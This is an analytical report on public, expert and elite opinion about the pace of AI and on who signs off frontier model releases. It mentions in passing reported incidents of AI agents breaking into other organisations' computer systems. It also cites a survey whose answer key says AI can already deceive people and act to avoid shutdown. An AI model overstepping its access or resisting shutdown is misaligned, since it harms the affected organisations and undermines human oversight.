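Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans, in nearly the same words, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. This consistency is unusual. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found no comprehensive long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and found that survey questions vary so much that results are hard to compare. The following figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

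| | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, 18–29 | More concerned, 30–49 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
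| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after ChatGPT came out, and the total has hardly moved since. In 2021, Pew prefaced the question with a short definition of AI and referred to "computer programs". The result was almost the same in 2022, after the wording changed, so the new wording cannot explain the later jump.

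Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's individual figures for each age group are less certain because they come from smaller samples, but concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell in each of the three years.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Jobs may be part of the reason, since adults under 30 have most of their careers ahead of them. The share of this group who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

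The population as a whole shows the same combination of use and worry. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed this question somewhat, and about a quarter now use one every day. About six in ten users say chatbots help their productivity, and one in ten say chatbots hurt it. Yet 63% of adults in the 2026 survey said AI was advancing too quickly. People can find a tool useful at work and still fear its effect on the labour market.

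People also tend to expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew's survey, 40% predicted a negative effect on society and 31% a negative effect on them personally. Dreksler and colleagues describe a wider gap in Britain in 2023, when 64% of adults expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created but only 14% worried about their current job.

These findings don't fit the hope that familiarity makes people more willing to accept AI, but they also don't show that using AI causes concern. Chatbots spread while newspapers were publishing many stories about job losses, and young people might have become just as worried without ever using a chatbot.

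### Party differences

For most of the time AI has been a political issue, Democrats and Republicans have held similar views on it. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the October Economist/YouGov poll, the figures were 82% and 59%. The gap grew from 5 points to 23, though the comparison is rough because the October poll covered only registered voters. September polls by AP-NORC and CBS News found similar gaps, of 22 and 27 points respectively.

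Politics is a likely cause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. President Trump rejected the idea because of competition with China, and Democrats attacked him for doing so in the midterm campaign. Many voters who had no firm view on the speed of AI could now adopt their party's.

But party loyalty cannot explain everything, since the share of independents who thought AI was moving too quickly rose from 59% to 74% over the same months. People may have been reacting to news of several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems.

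Trust in regulators also shifts with politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Answers to survey questions about "the government" partly reflect people's views of whoever is running it.

### How other countries differ

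Public opinion in the United States is a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. Chapter 9 of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In that survey, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said such products made them nervous. These shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents held both views.

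People in Southeast Asia are among the most optimistic about AI. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more people there were excited than nervous. North Americans and Europeans were mostly less excited and more nervous. But between 2022 and 2025, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in one year.

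Expectations about work differ just as much. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

The differences in trust are the most relevant to release decisions. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, compared with 54% on average and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Singaporeans may welcome a new model partly because they expect somebody competent to deal with its problems. The American figure depends on the question. In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively.

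International comparisons also have weaknesses. Stanford HAI warns that one large online survey in 47 countries over-represented young, urban and educated people in some emerging economies, particularly Nigeria. The researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. But online surveys miss people who are never online, who can be a large part of the public in poorer countries.

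These differences create a problem for any developer that claims to release a system when society is ready. Developers usually release a hosted model in most countries on the same day, so they must either keep it from Indonesians who want it until American opinion shifts or release it sooner than many Americans think they should.

### Whether some AI should exist at all

Asking people how fast AI should develop presupposes that the technology is coming and leaves only its timing open. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covered more than timing. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. The survey described two kinds of system: "expert-level" AI, which works independently and matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds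 the best people at virtually everything.

For expert-level AI, 56% of respondents said that developers should never build it, or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, the figure was 64%. About 17% were content with normal business processes for developing expert-level AI or wanted it developed as fast as possible, and about 16% held one of these views on superhuman AI.

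The 64% combines the 30% of adults who said never to superhuman AI with the 34% who would accept it on a condition. Evidence that people could control it might be enough to change the second group's minds. A developer could in principle provide that evidence, but the survey did not establish whose evidence they would believe.

People also care about the benefits. In the survey, 83% of respondents accepted curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 64% accepted the most common reason against it, that systems might pursue their goals in harmful ways. Most people still wanted proof of safety first, so a developer cannot assume that someone who is enthusiastic about cures has agreed to the release of the system that might find them.

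Acceptance also varies by use. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. An Ipsos and Google survey described by Stanford HAI asked about AI companions, which people use for friendship or emotional support. About half of respondents worldwide felt at least some excitement, but 36% of Americans were not excited at all, the largest share in any country surveyed. Pew found that only 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship.

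### Who people think should decide

A September 2026 poll asked 1,502 registered voters who should decide the future of AI development. Democrats and Republicans agreed that it should be the American public and not billionaires in Silicon Valley, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The poll's sponsor, a new nonprofit called Who Decides, had an interest in that answer. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) describes the group. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on the safety of advanced AI. He had just lost a congressional primary in which a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president spent more than $7.6 million against him, while another group, with $20 million from Anthropic, supported him.

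Asking voters to choose between the public and billionaires favours the public, and they might have answered differently if the alternative had been scientists or a regulator. "The public should decide" can also mean several things, from a referendum to a stronger role for Congress, and some who agree with it may only want technology executives to have less power. The result is still evidence that voters do not think they have authorised the present arrangement.

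Bryson Gillette gave people a list of organisations that might decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing the technology came fourth. Respondents thus preferred expert bodies to elected ones or companies. Those who scored worst on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do ranked the companies first.

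People's confidence in the obvious candidates is low:

- **Company leaders.** In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
- **The government.** Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.
- **The parties.** About 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it.

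Most Americans nevertheless want the government to do more. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can distrust the government and still want it to do more, just as someone can think the police are incompetent and still want them to investigate a burglary.

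One option is to share regulation among several bodies. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 international survey in which 67% of people supported regulation by government and existing regulators, 67% by an independent AI regulator, 64% by industry and 70% by several of these together. The slight preference for sharing may be real, but respondents may also have been agreeing with whatever the interviewer proposed, since about two-thirds approved of each option, including industry regulating itself.

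### Which parts of preparedness surveys measure

Most of these surveys measure acceptance, meaning whether people welcome AI, how fast they want it to arrive and whom they trust with it. They provide much less information about the other three parts of preparedness.

Surveys can measure understanding only if they test it. More than half of the respondents to Ipsos' international survey said they had a good understanding of AI, but self-ratings are only weakly related to tested knowledge. Bryson Gillette's survey tested respondents on what AI systems could already do, and 24% of adults got at least 12 of the 16 items right. High scorers were more worried than low scorers. For example, 79% of high scorers regarded possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

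Higher scorers worried more, partly because of how the test was designed. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and can take actions to avoid being shut down. A person who believes those things scores higher and also has more to worry about, so the result is weaker evidence that people worry more as they learn more. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced, and those who used AI often, had opinions closer to those of the low scorers. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for technology companies.

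Usage figures show how many people have tried chatbots, but very little about how well they use them. Questions about trust in regulators measure what people believe about society's defences, which may be better or worse than they think. Surveys would therefore be a poor way to check whether a country could cope with a model that finds software flaws, though they might show whether its people wanted to try.

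### How firm the answers are

Few people have thought about how fast AI should develop before a pollster asks them. Many then base their answer on whatever is in their minds, such as a recent headline, a film or the question's wording. When the Associated Press asked a truck driver from Minnesota about AI, he brought up "Terminator" and added that he had no way of controlling the technology.

Pollsters can reduce the number of improvised answers by making it easy to say "not sure". In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, but more than a third were unsure. Pew also offered "not sure" in its question about the pace of AI, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC reported no such answer. Its share for "too fast" was nearly the same as Pew's (64% compared with 63%), but its shares for "about right"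 and "not fast enough" were higher. This suggests that undecided people do not automatically choose "too fast", although the polls were seven months apart.

A more serious problem is that some respondents agree with whatever policy they are asked about. In the Bryson Gillette survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. At least a third must have supported both. Someone might reasonably want a pause followed by slow development, but the answers from respondents with low knowledge scores are harder to reconcile. Heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches in that group, yet 39% of the group supported unrestricted development. A campaign that asked about only one of these policies could report broad support for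 it.

People also rank AI low among their concerns. In the poll for Who Decides, it came last of 13 issues. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 8,559 people online in January, found it 29th out of 39, though no issue had gained more in importance over the previous year. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity but did not put it in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

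Either these respondents do not fully believe their answer, or they believe it only as a distant prospect. Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls showed that Americans disliked the idea of ending the constitutional right but gave little indication of how strongly they would react when the Supreme Court ended it. Opinion on AI could change just as abruptly after a disaster, and a developer that had relied on the public's earlier calm would have misjudged what people were prepared to accept.

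Until something like that happens, politicians can disregard the majority at little political risk. Gioino points to gun control, where more than half of Americans have wanted stricter laws for decades and close to 90% in both parties support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. Voters who want slower AI but choose their representatives for other reasons give those representatives little incentive to slow it, while AI policy is the main concern of companies with billions of dollars at stake. The issue's low priority among voters therefore helps explain how release decisions can depart from public opinion, but it doesn't mean the public has agreed to those decisions.

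## Surveys that compare AI experts, founders and officials with the public

Most surveys that compare elite and public opinion on AI cover researchers, and fewer cover executives, investors or officials. AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but the two groups want similar things from regulators.

### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

The fullest comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year, and interviewed 30 of the experts at length.

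No ready-made list of AI experts in the United States existed, so Pew compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. These included research meetings such as NeurIPS, trade events, and conferences on ethics and policy. A professor of machine learning, a bank's data scientist and a lawyer who had given a talk on AI could all qualify.

Pew identified 8,377 people and received complete answers from 12% of them. It could not weight these answers to match all AI experts, because nobody knows the makeup of that group, so the results strictly describe only the people who replied. Of these, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. The low response rate is unlikely to have created this gap. For the whole list to be no more positive than the public, only about 12% of those who did not reply could have expected a positive effect, a smaller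 share than among the public.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
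| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

The public was less positive than the experts, though a third of adults expected AI's effects on the country to be equally good and bad, and another 16% were unsure. Experts were more pessimistic than the public on some questions. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

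### What experts and the public agree on

Although experts were optimistic about AI, 56% of them worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating it than that it would go too far, as did about six in ten adults in the Pew surveys. Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (55% of experts and 59% of the public) and in the government to regulate it effectively (53% and 62%).

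Similar shares of experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But experts were twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they had, and a quarter of the public did not know how much control they wanted.

Experts and the public also shared several worries. About two-thirds of adults and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Only about one in ten in either group thought AI would be good for elections. But only 25% of experts were concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of adults.

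These experts expected AI to do a lot of good and still wanted more oversight of the companies building it, so a developer can't use their optimism as an argument against oversight.

### Divisions among the experts

Male AI experts were much more optimistic about AI than female experts, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting it to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was much smaller among the general public, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI, and 81% of men and 64% of women expected it to benefit them personally.

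These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, with the same views as the women who replied, about 50% of the experts would have been positive about AI's effect on the country instead of 56%. That is still almost three times the share among the public, so having more men among the experts explains only a small part of the gap.

Three-quarters of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought that the people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought so for women's views. The figures were 73% for the views of white adults, 27% for those of Black adults and 25% for those of Hispanic adults. Too few Black and Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their opinions separately.

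The most revealing difference for release decisions is between experts at universities and those at private companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost exactly the same share as among the public, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

### Other surveys of researchers

Researchers in other countries show a similar pattern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a University College London survey from June and July 2024. The survey invited a random selection of people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive, and fewer than one in ten replied. Respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations.

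The survey repeated some questions from a 2023 survey of the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, while the public sample was only British and was surveyed a year earlier. However, the British researchers did not differ much from the rest.

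Both groups chose the same top three possible harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They therefore disagree mainly about what benefits AI will bring.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. No single worry dominated. About 11% named malicious use and only 3% named existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Just 0.1%, or about four people, named the public's lack of involvement in governing AI. The question allowed only one answer, so researchers may have had other worries, but few seem to regard public representation as the main problem.

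An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers tended to attribute public attitudes to a lack of knowledge. They wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", closer to the use of AI than to the choice of what to build. Yet most thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

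O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey in which Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists expected both to be high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

All of these results are becoming dated. Pew ran its surveys when only a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the London survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. An even older study, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of 524 machine-learning researchers with those of Americans surveyed in 2018.

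The public's views have probably changed little since the Pew comparison, because overall concern has been flat since 2023. Experts' views may have changed more, because they have since seen AI agents break into other organisations' computers. Only a new survey could show whether the gap is still as wide.

### Forecasts by experts and the public

Experts and the public may be imagining different technology when they answer surveys about their attitudes to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects numerical predictions from both groups. Stanford HAI reports that the public's forecasts of what AI will be able to do matched the experts' in only 9% of cases. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median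 was 10%.

A later round asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On this question, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting a wide range of events, expected it even sooner, in 2028. Rapid progress may make all three dates look too late, but they still show that experts expected faster change than the public did.

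These results are relevant to the public's understanding, one of the four parts of preparedness. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still underestimate how capable the next system will be. If many people do, a release that a developer considers gradual may shock them.

Company leaders seem to be further from the public than the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely with each other, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

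### Technology founders and officials

A company's founder usually has more influence over a product than a researcher does. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed American technology entrepreneurs about their politics. According to the Cato Institute's *What would life be like if we overthrew politicians*, the survey compared about 600 founders and company leaders with ordinary Democratic and Republican voters and with party donors.

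The founders were more liberal than all but the most committed progressives on taxes, trade and social issues, but more conservative than most Republicans on regulation, as two of the researchers explained in an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Broockman and colleagues argue that people who become leaders in one industry can share distinctive political preferences, partly because they share certain predispositions.

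These founders are a different group from the experts in the Pew survey, most of whom worried about too little regulation. If founders of AI companies resemble them, they may disagree with both the public and their own field about regulation, the issue that matters most for releases. But the founder surveys took place years before ChatGPT and covered the technology industry in general. Attitudes to regulation in general may also be a poor guide to attitudes to regulating AI.

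Officials are a third group. In September 2026, state lawmakers who sponsored what they called the three strongest state laws on advanced AI described recent misbehaviour by AI agents as "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The Trump administration was meanwhile arguing that international rules for AI would hold the United States back in its competition with China. These statements show that officials disagree, but only a representative survey of legislators or regulators could measure how many are on each side.

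### The call by AI company employees

The clearest sign that elite opinion is divided came from employees of the AI companies, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. An unofficial copy of that day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. A week later the total was more than 1,300, according to a member of Congress's statement of support, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

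The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow down automated AI development. News reports often described it as a call for an international slowdown, but as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it would prepare for a future slowdown without changing the pace now. A signatory could consistently oppose any slowdown today, whereas most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to slow down or stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of their systems.

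The signatories said they turned to the government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among company leaders that AI development may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules and a way to check that everyone follows them.

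The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects critics' main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that "they could just stop", and The Next Web pointed out that the signatories included the chief executives who set the pace. Others suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That suspicion is hard to test, because a company that sincerely wanted safety rules might ask for the same ones as a company that wanted protection from rivals.

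The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of employees agree, because people choose whether to sign, and those who disagree or are afraid to sign aren't counted. The statement is good evidence that a substantial group inside the companies, including some very senior people, wants the option of slowing down, but not that most employees do.

AI companies also disagree about how to release their models. Anthropic did not sign a joint letter supporting open-weights models, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Three days later, it published its own position, warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks but denying that it had ever advocated a ban. Employees can also oppose their employer. In *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, Paoli (2025) reports that the signatories warned that Amazon's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy,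 to our jobs, and to the earth".

Experts and the public are far apart on whether AI will benefit the country, but many company employees are closer to the public than to the federal government on whether somebody should be able to slow it down. "Elite opinion" is therefore too broad a term for deciding whose views prevail in a release.

### Knowledge, interests and values

Experts may be more optimistic than the public because they know more about AI, because they have more to gain from it or because they care about different things. Better information might close a gap in knowledge, but it would do little about differences in interests or values.

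Suppose that releasing a model would bring society benefits worth 100 points, with a 1 in 50 chance of a disaster costing 4,000 points. The expected harm is 80 points, so a researcher who simply compares the two would release the model. Other people might reach a different decision, or the same decision for a worse reason:

- A citizen who mistakenly thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 20 puts the expected harm at 200 points and would hold the model back. Better information could change her mind.
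- Her neighbour accepts the researcher's estimate but counts harm double when it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. He puts the expected harm at 160 points and also opposes release. More testing would not change his mind unless it lowered the estimated risk.
- An employee thinks the expected harm is 120 points, which is more than the benefit to society. She favours release anyway because her own shares would gain an amount she values at 30 points.

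Differences in knowledge probably explain part of the actual gap. Nearly all of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, and the public was more often unsure how to answer. But ignorance doesn't easily explain why British adults and AI researchers chose the same three main harms while disagreeing so much about benefits. In the Bryson Gillette survey, Americans who knew more about what AI can do were also more worried, although the test asked about some alarming abilities. To measure the effect of knowledge, researchers could give balanced information to a random half of a public sample and see whether its answers move towards the experts'. They could also check whose forecasts come true.

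Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, so they have a clear interest in it. But company experts were only somewhat more optimistic than university experts, with 63% and 55% expecting a positive effect on the country. Even the university figure was 38 points above the public's, which suggests that business interests did not cause most of the experts' optimism. Where experts worked made a much bigger difference to their trust in companies. Academics' careers and research grants also depend on AI, so comparing them with company experts does not entirely remove self-interest. Following the same researchers as they moved between universities and companies would be a better test.

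The difference between men and women among the experts suggests that values matter too, because there is no obvious reason why the men would know so much more about AI. But the men and women may work in different specialities or have different career prospects. A survey could separate values from knowledge by describing an imaginary model, stating its benefits and risks in numbers, and asking experts and the public whether to release it. If experts and the public still gave different answers, they would probably be weighing the same facts differently. This would only work if respondents believed the numbers, and people who distrust AI companies might not.

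### The case for leaving release to experts

The people who build and test an AI system can measure things the public cannot easily find out, such as how often it helps with a cyberattack, whether users can get around its safeguards and how it compares with earlier models. Publishing some of this information would help attackers. Decisions may also be urgent, and a well-informed team can act in an afternoon. Many people accept this reasoning for medicines, which they take without reading the trial data. Americans have put scientific organisations and regulatory agencies ahead of companies when asked who should decide on advanced AI.

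This is a strong argument for having experts estimate risks, but a weaker one for letting them decide which risks are acceptable, because that depends on how much people value what they might gain or lose and on who would be harmed. An engineer can estimate that a voice-imitation model will lead to 2,000 additional frauds a year, but she cannot work out from her training whether better audiobooks are worth the additional fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues define risks broadly as possible threats to things that people value, including livelihoods and social institutions, so by their definition experts need to know what people value before they can list the relevant risks.

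Judging readiness takes more than knowledge of AI. A machine-learning researcher may have no idea whether banks can detect a new kind of fraud or whether schools have trained their teachers. Bankers and teachers are the experts on those questions. Acceptance is another matter again, since people do not need a degree to know whether they want a technology in their lives. Researchers can also misjudge how people see their own experience. In Pew's survey, 79% of experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults thought they did so themselves. (The experts may be right, because people often use AI without noticing.)

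Leaving a decision to experts also doesn't settle it, because they disagree too much. A panel of university researchers might trust a developer's promises much less than a panel from private companies would, so whoever picks the panel has considerable influence over its verdict.

A sensible compromise is to let experts estimate how likely a system is to cause harm and have somebody answerable to the public set the limit it must meet. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) that the independent evaluators AI companies have agreed to admit would judge systems against risk thresholds the companies define. Evaluators could do this work perfectly and still have no say in how much danger is acceptable.

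According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, an open letter with more than 50,000 signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Requiring both is demanding and would be excessive for an ordinary chatbot, but it accounts for the possibility that scientists could be satisfied with a system's safety while the public still did not want it.

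### The people who sign off releases

Most AI experts do not approve releases. Pew counted people as experts if they had written a paper or given a talk, and those at private companies need not have worked for an AI developer. More than three-quarters of the researchers in the London survey were at universities or research organisations. Broockman and colleagues surveyed founders of all kinds of technology companies. None of these surveys was designed to sample the people who approve the release of leading AI systems, so the gap of 56% to 17% between experts and the public does not measure how far those people are from the public.

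Employees of AI companies could be more optimistic than the average expert, since they chose to work there and often own shares. They could also be more worried, because they see dangerous abilities in testing before anyone else. One of Pew's interviewees, an expert at a private company, doubted that responsibility played much of a role in how quickly companies release something. That is one person's impression, but it raises the possibility that people inside a company disagree with its decisions.

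The signatures of chief executives on "Pacing the Frontier" are closer to the right evidence, but a public statement is also a message to governments, customers and staff, and an executive might answer differently in private. An independent organisation could promise anonymity to the executives, board members and safety staff involved in releases, and ask them the same questions that Pew asks the public. It would have to combine answers from several companies, because so few people at each company make these decisions that readers could otherwise guess who said what.

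Even an honest survey of this kind would measure opinions, not decisions. An executive who agrees with the public that AI is moving too fast may still approve a release because a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

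## Records of particular releases: who decided and whose views counted

AI companies publish rules on who approves a release, and a few well-known releases are documented well enough to compare with those rules. In each, the developer made the first decision. Users, regulators and officials sometimes changed what happened next, but the public had no formal say.

### Sign-off rules at three companies

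The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff that recommends safeguards for new models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework sets out the test a model has to pass, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI places each model in a tier according to what it can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a second-tier model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a third-tier model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI then judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and doesn't release the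 model if that risk exceeds the level the company itself has decided is acceptable.

The framework focuses on severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It would probably not cover a voice-imitation model that criminals used for thousands of separate frauds, even if banks were completely unprepared. OpenAI could still restrict such a model under other policies.

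According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's models must pass a safety review before employees outside research use them, and another before public release.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on the report and on any plans for deployment. The board learns of their decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

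The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the company relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, meaning that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Requiring approval in this case is sensible, since every company in a race could make that argument and be right while the total danger kept growing.

Anthropic requires an outside review of a report only when the report covers models capable of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress and its public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review in other cases. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release, and because they have 30 days to comment, their comments may arrive after the executives have acted.

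Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" similarly goes on general release only after a corporate governance body has judged the written safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, all of them inside Google.

None of the three companies makes public preparedness or public opinion a condition of release. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from experts and "other stakeholders". Anthropic has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. It can consider what the public wants in that explanation, but doesn't have to. Anthropic's employees can report breaches of the policy through internal channels, and many of them see the unredacted risk reports, but members of the public have no equivalent.

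The companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic (2023) had revised its policy seven times by May 2026. Some changes increased outside scrutiny. One in April 2026, for example, gave the Trust its power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, but a later revision could remove that power.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only its smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI made these decisions itself. At first it had little besides its own judgement to rely on, because nobody outside the company had used the model.

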